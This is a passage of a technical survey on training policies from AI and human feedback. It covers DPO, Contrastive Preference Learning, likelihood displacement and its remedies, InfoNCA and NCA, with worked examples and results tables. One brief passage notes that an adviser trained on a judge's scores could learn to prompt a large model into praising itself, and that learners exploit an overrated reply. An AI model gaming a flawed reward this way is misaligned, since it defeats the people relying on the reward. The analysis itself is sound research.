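| Human or other expert demonstrations | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Also actions that GPT-4 suggested | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Also actions that the small judge approved | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
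| Also one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

GPT-4 wrote about 100,000 tokens each for its suggestions and the judge's training data. Its suggestions made the policy worse on two of the three tasks, while its judgements helped on all three. This agrees with the results of Klissarov and colleagues and with the general assumption that evaluating is easier than acting.

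The gains in the third row are only 1.3 to 2.2 points. Most of the improvement came from practice in the test environments, where the judge needed neither demonstrations nor further calls to GPT-4. It isn't clear how much of this improvement was due to the judge's accuracy. On Touchdown, the judge agreed poorly with GPT-4 in new environments, with an F1 score of 43.9 out of 100, yet the policy still gained over 5 points compared with demonstrations alone. Training on more text from those environments might explain part of that gain.

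### Which small learner to choose

The amounts of feedback in the table are those in the experiments, not minimum requirements.

| Method | What training changes | Feedback used | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | A predictor of ratings, about 2,000 parameters | About 1,000 ratings in 15 minutes | Results show within seconds and ratings stay consistent |
| COACH | The policy, roughly 200 parameters on the robot | Under two minutes of button presses per behaviour | The trainer rates improvement |
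| Rewards from a language model's comparisons | A reward model, then a small policy | No human ratings | A simulator allows many attempts |
| RL4F | A critic of 770 million parameters | 253 to 14,230 examples for plans and summaries, with reference answers and critiques | The large model can revise but its weights are out of reach |
| Retroformer | 0.53 or 2.25 million parameters of a 7-billion-parameter writer | 267 to 3,383 scored reflections | The agent can retry and knows when it has failed |
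| Bandit over saved prompts | A predictor of reward for each prompt | From about 40 attempts per prompt to thousands | A few prompts differ a lot in quality |
| Language Feedback Model | A judge and a policy of 770 million parameters each | About 100,000 tokens from GPT-4, plus demonstrations | Single steps are easy to judge |

A small learner can't correct a wrong reward. If TAMER learned from the judge in the running example, it would choose D every time once it had seen D's score. Keeping the large model's weights fixed doesn't prevent the problem, because an adviser trained on the same scores would learn to prompt the large model to praise itself.

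Advice also cannot give the large model an ability it lacks. Even with correct critiques, GPT-3 sorted only 75.9% of the lists. A critic could have earned a reward on the rest only if it found wording that worked better than the correct critiques.

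## Contrastive losses on preferred and rejected behaviour

A small reinforcement learner has to act, collect a reward and act again. If someone has already compared two pieces of behaviour, a contrastive loss can train the policy on that comparison without a reward model or further attempts by the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this for single replies, and Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) does it for multi-step behaviour.

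### Direct preference optimization

The derivation starts from the formula that expresses the reward through the best policy of the KL-regularized objective:

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\alpha\log Z(x)$ cancels when this formula replaces both of them:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

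Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with the implicit reward $\hat r$ as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons can't determine that offset, so the substitution excludes nothing that matters.

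The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\alpha\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

A training step pushes the probability of the preferred reply up and that of the rejected one down. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$, which gives more weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

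Suppose a judge prefers A to C in the running example, and α is 0.2. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$. If training raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.36 and lowers that of C from 0.28 to 0.20, the implicit rewards become $0.2\log1.2=0.036$ and $0.2\log0.714=-0.067$. The difference is 0.104, and the loss falls to 0.643.

The derivation assumes that $\pi_0$ produced the pairs, but developers often reuse public datasets whose replies came from another model. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train the starting policy to imitate the preferred replies, which brings it closer to the model that produced the data.

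### From ratings and critiques to pairs

If a judge gives scores, a developer can sample two replies to a prompt and label the higher-scoring one preferred. A judge that writes critiques can critique both replies and then name the better one. A critique of a single reply also works if a model uses it to revise the reply, because the original and the revision then form a pair.

Coarse labels produce many ties, so the tie-breaking rule can determine which reply is preferred in most pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse unsafe requests. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and a separate reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the reward model determined which one was preferred.

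A pair also doesn't record the size of the difference. The judge in the running example scores A 0.2 above B and 0.4 above C, but both pairs enter the data as "A is better". They start with the same loss and get the same weight.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, with the judge's scores as rewards, A should beat B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%. If the labels had those frequencies, DPO at α = 0.2 would multiply the odds of A over B by 2.7 and the odds of A over C by 7.4, which exactly matches the KL-regularized optimum. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and it takes about 1,600 per pair to distinguish 55% from 60% with reasonable confidence.

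When the higher score always wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is for a reward model, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected reply's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of α. To predict odds of only 9 to 1 that the judge prefers A, a policy with α = 0.2 has to multiply the odds of A over C by $9^5$, or about 59,000. So the temperature no longer fixes where training ends up, and how far the policy moves depends on when the developer stops. (Some contrastive losses avoid this by using the scores themselves, as the next section explains.)

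### From summed reward to regret

A robot's behaviour consists of many actions, so a person compares two segments of behaviour rather than two single actions. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger total reward. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. In one segment the robot moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away, but it doesn't reach the goal in either. Both totals are zero, so the model predicts an even split, although nearly anyone would prefer the first segment.

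Knox and colleagues found that modelling preferences by summed rewards didn't match real human preferences. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) cites this work and assumes instead that preferences follow regret, which is how much worse an action is than acting optimally from the same situation.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and let $V^*(s)$ be the expected future reward from acting optimally straight away. The optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, and regret is its negative. With a discount $\gamma$ for later steps, the probability that a person prefers segment $\tau^+$ to segment $\tau^-$ is

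$$P(\tau^+\succ\tau^-)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

COACH also treats human feedback as an advantage, but one relative to the agent's current policy, so a rating goes out of date as the agent improves. The advantage here is relative to the best policy, which doesn't change during training, so old comparisons stay valid whichever policy produced the behaviour.

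### Contrastive Preference Learning

To train a policy on these preferences without estimating $A^*$, Hejna and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It adds a bonus of $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to each reward, which favours varied behaviour. This has the same effect on the best policy as a KL penalty with a uniform starting policy, so the exponential formula applies again, with $Q^*$ as the reward:

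$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha)}$$

In this setting, $V^*(s)$ includes the future bonuses and equals α times the logarithm of the denominator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)$$

So the optimal advantage is α times the log-probability that the best policy gives to the action. Put this into the preference model, replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy, and the result is a logistic loss:

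$$\ell_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

DPO is a special case. If each segment is a single action and both are taken from the same situation, $V^*$ cancels and the regret model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing the uniform policy with a starting policy then gives the DPO loss.

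Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons and people choose by regret. For limited data, they prove only that the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This guarantee is weak because any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\alpha\log\pi$.

Apart from the discount, the loss also weights every action in the preferred segment equally. If the robot fumbles once in an otherwise good segment, the update makes the fumble more likely too. As with a single score for a whole reply, only further comparisons can correct this.

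### Keeping probability on actions in the data

Suppose a situation offers three actions, and the data compare only the first two, each of which wins half the time. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two actions, so a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and a policy with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit the comparisons perfectly. The second policy takes the third action 80% of the time, even though nobody has judged that action.

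CPL's conservative regularizer multiplies the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\lambda\alpha\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

If both segments become less likely by the same factor, the two sums no longer cancel, and the loss rises. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that stays with the two known actions and 1.43 for the other policy. Without the regularizer, the loss is 0.69 for both.

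### The MetaWorld experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer or picking an object from a bin. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 attempts with each, and cut segments of 64 steps from the recordings. The dense dataset has 2,500 segments, all ranked against each other. The sparse dataset has 20,000 segments but 10,000 comparisons, so each segment appears in only one comparison.

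The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses it to train a policy by reinforcement learning on the recorded data. The other baselines were imitation of the preferred segments, imitation of the best recorded attempts, and PPO, which trained for an additional 3.84 million steps in the environment.

With dense comparisons, CPL beat the reinforcement-learning methods on five of the six tasks. With sparse comparisons, it beat earlier methods on five of six when the policy received exact positions. CPL's lead over P-IQL was smaller when the policy worked from camera images. With dense comparisons, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one, and with sparse comparisons, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks.

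CPL took fewer resources to train in every case, because it trains one network, while P-IQL trains a reward model, two value functions and a policy. On images, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

Two features of the data flatter CPL. A full ranking of 2,500 segments contains over three million comparisons, and even an efficient sorting procedure would have to ask a person about 25,000 times. The labels also came from an expert policy's estimates of regret, so the experiment assumes that preferences follow regret and can't test whether people's do. (P-IQL probably benefited from these labels as well, since advantages make an unusually informative reward.)

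Hejna and colleagues also used real human preferences on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 or 500 comparisons each. Since this was too little data for CPL, they trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. Higher scores are better:

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
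| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL beat P-IQL on three datasets but beat Preference Transformer, which uses a more elaborate reward model, on only one. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did poorly on the Walker replay data because the single person who labelled it followed fixed rules that didn't match regret. If they are right, CPL's advantage depends on how the labeller chooses.

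### A lower loss with a less likely good reply

The three-action example has a counterpart in DPO. Suppose training lowers A from 0.30 to 0.27 and C from 0.28 to 0.10. The implicit rewards are $0.2\log0.9=-0.021$ and $0.2\log0.357=-0.206$, and the loss is 0.605, lower than the 0.643 from the earlier move, which made A more likely. The loss depends only on the odds of A over C, which rise from 1.07 to 1.8 in the first move and to 2.7 in the second.

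In the second move, A and C together lose 0.21 of the probability, and the loss function doesn't determine where it goes. If B gets all of it, the average true quality rises from 0.54 to 0.64, which is higher than the 0.61 from the first move when B gets its spare 0.02. If D gets all of it, the average falls to 0.51.

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred replies falls even though the loss is also falling. They call it benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

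The effect couldn't happen if each reply's logit were a separate parameter. A DPO step would then raise A's logit, lower C's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so A's probability would always rise. But in a neural network, all replies share parameters. For example, a model might have a single feature that measures how negative an answer is, with values of 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Each answer's logit is its value times an adjustable number $h$. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower $h$. If $h$ falls by 1, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. This favours "No" over "Never" as intended, but "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer, gains the most.

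Razin and colleagues found this in real language models. They used DPO to train models on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-word answers. The table gives the preferred answer's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
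|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

In the first three rows, the two answers in each pair mean nearly the same thing, and both variants of the preferred word and answers with a different meaning gained probability. In the last row, the two answers are opposites, and the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

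For longer replies, their analysis leads to a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of the preferred reply to get $H^+$, and over those of the rejected reply to get $H^-$. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

They sorted the pairs in a standard preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Training lowered the log-probabilities of the preferred replies more in groups with higher scores, and raised them in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier researchers had proposed measuring the number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other, but this didn't predict the effect.

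### When displacement does damage

In the refusal experiment, DPO was used to train models to refuse unsafe requests, but they refused less often afterwards. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on test prompts. Most pairs contained two refusals, so training lowered the probability of the rejected one and, through the shared parameters, of refusals in general. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two harmful replies, the effect was the same.

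In other uses, DPO often improves a model while making the preferred replies less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), a study at Apple, offers an explanation. It compared each token's log-probability before and after DPO. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in a reply was typically about 10. A fall of that size in one token divides the probability of the whole reply by about 22,000, even if every other token stays as likely as before. The probability of one exact text is therefore a poor guide to the policy's behaviour, and a developer learns more by sampling new replies and reading them.

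*DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same effect in test data, where DPO sharply reduced the likelihood of both preferred and rejected replies. The effect also tends to persist. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, made four passes over the data while training Llama 3 to summarize Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three.

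Pipano and colleagues also explain why the KL penalty in DPO's derivation doesn't prevent this. They prove that the same loss results from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the replies in the data. In the running example, suppose the data compare only A and C, and A is preferred 60% of the time, as the judge's scores imply. The intended policy at α = 0.2 gives A 56% and C 7%. The best policy for the other objective gives A 4.1%, C 0.5% and nearly all the rest to D, which has the highest score and no penalty for leaving the starting policy. The odds of A over C are 7.9 to 1 under both policies, so the DPO loss is the same. Comparisons that include B and D would distinguish the two policies, but real datasets usually have only one pair per prompt.

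### Remedies

One remedy is to choose the data more carefully. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than changing the loss did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is a serious drawback where data are scarce.

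They compared it with the most common change, which adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term that trains the policy to imitate the preferred reply. A related loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty when the preferred reply becomes less likely than it was under the starting policy.

Im and colleagues argue that both put too much weight on the preferred reply itself. Their version, N-DPO, adds a penalty that keeps the total probability of the pair where it was:

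$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)+\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

In practice they adjust each probability for length. In the running example, the penalty is $0.001\lambda$ for the first move and $0.202\lambda$ for the second, so the first move has the lower total when $\lambda$ is above about 0.19. The penalty is the same whether the lost probability goes to B or to D, so it also discourages displacement that would be an improvement.

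The table compares the remedies on three models. The first number is the percentage of replies that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, corrected for length. The second is the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | OLMo, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
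| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures with all three models. According to the abstract, the relative gain in win rate for Llama is over 20%, but by these figures it is 15%. The SFT term, which had protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, made Llama's replies far worse than those of the untrained model. DPOP protected general knowledge but did not improve replies. The same penalty helped less when Im and colleagues added it to SimPO, a loss that doesn't use a starting policy. The win rate rose clearly for OLMo, but its test scores fell. For the other two models, the win rate fell slightly.

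Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence in the derivation. Each such divergence comes from a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t=\pi/\pi_0$. For KL, this function is $t\log t$, which is smallest at $t=0.37$, so a penalty that covers only the replies in the data is lowest when their probabilities have dropped to 37% of where they started. They prove that a function must have its minimum at 1 or above to resist displacement, and they choose $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, the implicit reward is

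$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac{\alpha}{t}\log t$$

As a reply becomes less likely, $t$ shrinks and the effective temperature $\alpha/t$ grows, which increases the penalty for a further fall in the preferred reply's likelihood. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's summaries to those of the untrained model.

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
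| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the untrained model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO. Displacement became milder but didn't disappear, and only 4.21% of the summaries that fell in the first pass kept falling. Their condition is necessary, but they don't claim it is sufficient. The running example is consistent with this, since SquaredPO gives a lower loss for the move that lowers A (0.454) than for the move that raises it (0.633).

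*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on the rejected reply according to the pair's current probabilities, so that the preferred reply keeps getting a useful training signal. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that take both images and text, constrains the two replies asymmetrically. Under ordinary DPO, the preferred reply's implicit reward rose briefly and then fell steadily. With ACPO, it stayed fairly stable, and most of the change was in the rejected reply.

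For ambiguous pairs, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) slightly changes the policy's parameters instead of applying the DPO loss, and checks whether the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. This test rules out the second move in the running example, because A's own probability has to rise.

These pairs may be worth keeping. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) objects to the common practice of discarding difficult pairs and those that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, presents examples in order of difficulty (curriculum learning). With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, MixDPO did better than both DPOP and DPO with an added imitation term. But that comparison used general preference data, where displacement is often harmless, so it doesn't show that near-identical refusals would be safe to keep.

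## Contrastive losses with numerical rewards, and how they compare with reinforcement learning

DPO trains a policy only on which of two replies was preferred. If a judge has scored four replies to a prompt, a developer using DPO has to turn the scores into pairs, which discards the size of the gaps between scores and often leaves out some of the replies. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, that train the policy on the scores themselves.

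### InfoNCA: matching target shares

InfoNCA starts from a guessing game. Someone draws one reply to a prompt from the best KL-regularized policy $\pi^*$ and $K-1$ replies from the starting policy $\pi_0$, shuffles them, and asks which one came from $\pi^*$. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it was reply $i$ is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x)$. This ratio equals $\exp(r_i/\alpha)/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for all $K$ replies. The answer is a softmax of the scores divided by α:

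$$t_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

These are the target shares. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives its predicted shares, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$q_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)/\pi_0(y_j\mid x)},\qquad \ell_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}t_i\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the targets. Each reply's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, is then its score divided by α, plus a constant that is the same for all replies. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, minimizing the loss gives the KL-regularized optimum.

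Chen and colleagues also multiply the log-ratios by a coefficient β before taking the softmax. The best-fitting policy is then proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/(\alpha\beta))$, so the effective temperature is αβ. The examples here use β = 1 unless otherwise noted.

DPO is the special case with two replies and α approaching zero. For A and C in the running example, the target shares are 0.88 and 0.12 at α = 0.2, and 0.9997 and 0.0003 at α = 0.05. In the limit they are 1 and 0, however small the gap between the scores. The loss then keeps only the preferred reply's term. With two replies, that reply's predicted share is the sigmoid of β times the difference in log-ratios, which gives the DPO loss with β as its temperature. The product αβ is zero in this limit, which also shows why DPO has no finite best difference in log-ratios when the higher score always wins.

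With α = 0.2, InfoNCA's best gap between the log-ratios is finite, and it is twice as large for A and C as for A and B.

### The example with and without the overrated reply

The table shows the targets at α = 0.2 and the policies that match them exactly. The last column assumes that D keeps its starting probability when the data don't include it.

| Reply | Judge's score | Target share, all four | Target share, no D | Starting probability | Trained on all four | Trained without D |
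|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.64 | – | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When the data include the wrong reply D, it receives nearly two thirds of the target. The final probabilities depend on the starting policy as well as these target shares, so D ends at 10%, five times its starting probability. Average true quality still rises from 0.54 to 0.72 because C loses most of its probability.

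If the data don't include D, the judge's mistake about it doesn't affect the loss, and average quality reaches 0.78. Small batches usually lack D because the starting policy rarely writes it. But missing replies can also block improvements. If the data contain only B and C, the targets are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss has no term for A, the best reply. If A and D then keep their starting probabilities, quality reaches only 0.62.

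Fixed data therefore limit both the errors the loss can amplify and the improvements it can find. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that offline preference losses in general are limited by their data and don't explore. A reinforcement learner would keep sampling, so it would find both A and D.

The figure of 0.78 depends on D staying at 2%, and InfoNCA doesn't ensure this. Like DPO, it fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of the replies it compares. A policy that gives A, B and C a tenth of the probabilities in the last column, and D the remaining 90%, has the same loss.

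### NCA: one reply at a time

NCA changes the guessing game. It takes a single reply and asks whether it came from $\pi^*$ or $\pi_0$. With $s_i=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_0(y_i\mid x))$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[t_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\Big]$$

The first term raises a reply's probability and the second lowers it. They balance when $e^{s_i}=Kt_i$, so a reply with more than an equal share of the target ends above its starting probability, and a reply with less ends below it. The loss now determines each reply's own probability as well as the ratios.

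Without D in the data, NCA's balance point is 60% for A, 29% for B and 8% for C. That leaves about 3% for all other replies, including D, so the policy that puts 90% on D is no longer a balance point.

This protects the preferred reply better than DPO does, but NCA is sure to favour only the reply with the highest score in the batch. If the batch contains D, A's share is 0.24, slightly less than a quarter, so NCA lowers A from 30% to 28%.

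The NCA loss can also decrease when the preferred reply becomes less likely, if the probability of the rejected one falls far enough. In the previous section, one training move raised the probability of A and lowered that of C a little, and another lowered A's slightly and C's a lot. With hard labels and β = 0.2, the NCA loss for this pair is 1.361 after the first move and 1.343 after the second. Lowering both probabilities by the same factor from their starting values raises the NCA loss but leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

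### What the scores added in practice

Chen and colleagues tested both losses by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions with four replies each. GPT-4 had scored each reply from 0 to 10. Their basic DPO run paired the best reply with another chosen at random. Two more runs formed pairs from all four replies. The last column gives the share of human comparisons won against basic DPO.

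| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Preferred to basic DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| DPO, best reply and one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best reply with each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA did best on both automatic tests, but GPT-4 judged those tests and also supplied the training scores. In the human comparisons, DPO with three pairs per prompt did about as well as the two new losses, although it does not train on the numerical scores.

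Another experiment varied the number of replies per prompt. With two, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as basic DPO. With four, it reached the figures in the table. The gain here therefore came from using numerical scores on more replies, and the scores alone contributed little.

NCA's advantage was larger on reasoning. Here Chen and colleagues used UltraInteract, a dataset for mathematics, coding and logic. Because its data are preference pairs, InfoNCA would have been identical to DPO. The table gives averages over eight tests.

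| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 24.5% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| Mixtral, 8×7 billion | 56.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |

DPO lowered the larger model's scores on six of the eight tests. With the smaller model, nearly all of NCA's lead over DPO came from three sets of school-level mathematics problems, and NCA did worse than DPO on HumanEval, a coding test (26.8% against 31.7%). NCA raised the probability of the preferred replies, while DPO lowered it. Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference in scores, because the preferred reply to a reasoning problem is often the correct solution and has few good alternatives. They think DPO may work better than NCA for summaries or role-playing, where the preferred reply is just the better of two.

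They also varied α and β. DPO sometimes collapsed when the policy moved far from its start, while NCA did not.

### Pushing the policy away from poorly rated behaviour

The rating-based method in an earlier section uses ratings only to train a reward predictor. *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also uses them in the reinforcement learner's objective, adding a contrastive term that rewards behavior unlike that in low-rated segments.

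They fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution $D_i$ to the situations and actions in each rating class below the top one, and another, $D_\pi$, to the policy's recent behaviour. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\tau)\big]+\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\omega_i\,\mathrm{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D_\pi)$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total predicted reward of a run and $n$ is the number of classes. The weight $\omega_i$ is 1.0 for the worst class, 0.5 for the next, then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06. (The published formula has a minus sign before the sum, which would pull the policy towards the bad behaviour. Wu and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their text.)

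The extra term pushes the policy away from some replies without specifying which replies should replace them. If a class contained only reply C, the divergence would be $-\log\pi(C)$, which grows without limit as C becomes rarer and is the same whether A or D replaces C. Only the learned reward can distinguish between A and D. The term also pushes the policy away from the second-best class, which may contain good behaviour.

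The experiments used three simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs per setting. The numbers are average rewards for three, four, five and six rating classes.

| Task | Reward predictor only | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 163 / 239 / 205 / 235 | 201 / 227 / 183 / 206 |
| Walker | 633 / 606 / 723 / 798 | 724 / 742 / 754 / 825 |
| Quadruped | 454 / 308 / 228 / 200 | 420 / 477 / 742 / 307 |

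The term helped on Walker in every setting, but on HalfCheetah only with three classes. The 742 for Quadruped is suspicious because its unrounded value and standard error are identical to those for Walker with four classes. Wu and colleagues do describe a large gain in the learning curves for Quadruped, so the improvement may be real even if the number is wrong.

When each method uses its best number of classes and the suspicious value is left out, the differences are small: 227 against 239 on HalfCheetah, 825 against 798 on Walker and 477 against 454 on Quadruped. By that comparison, the term mostly made up for a poorly chosen number of classes.

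### Subtracting the starting policy's score

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, contrast each new reply with what the starting policy would have written. Before training, they sample $k$ replies to each prompt from the starting policy and score them. During PPO, the reward is

$$r_c(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r\big(x,y_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

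In the running example, with enough stored replies, these rewards equal the advantages under the starting policy, and D still ranks above A.

The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt and the stored replies, so it changes neither the average policy gradient nor the KL-regularized optimum. GRPO would remove it anyway by subtracting the group's mean. It can still reduce noise in PPO, whose critic would otherwise have to learn each prompt's typical score from scratch.

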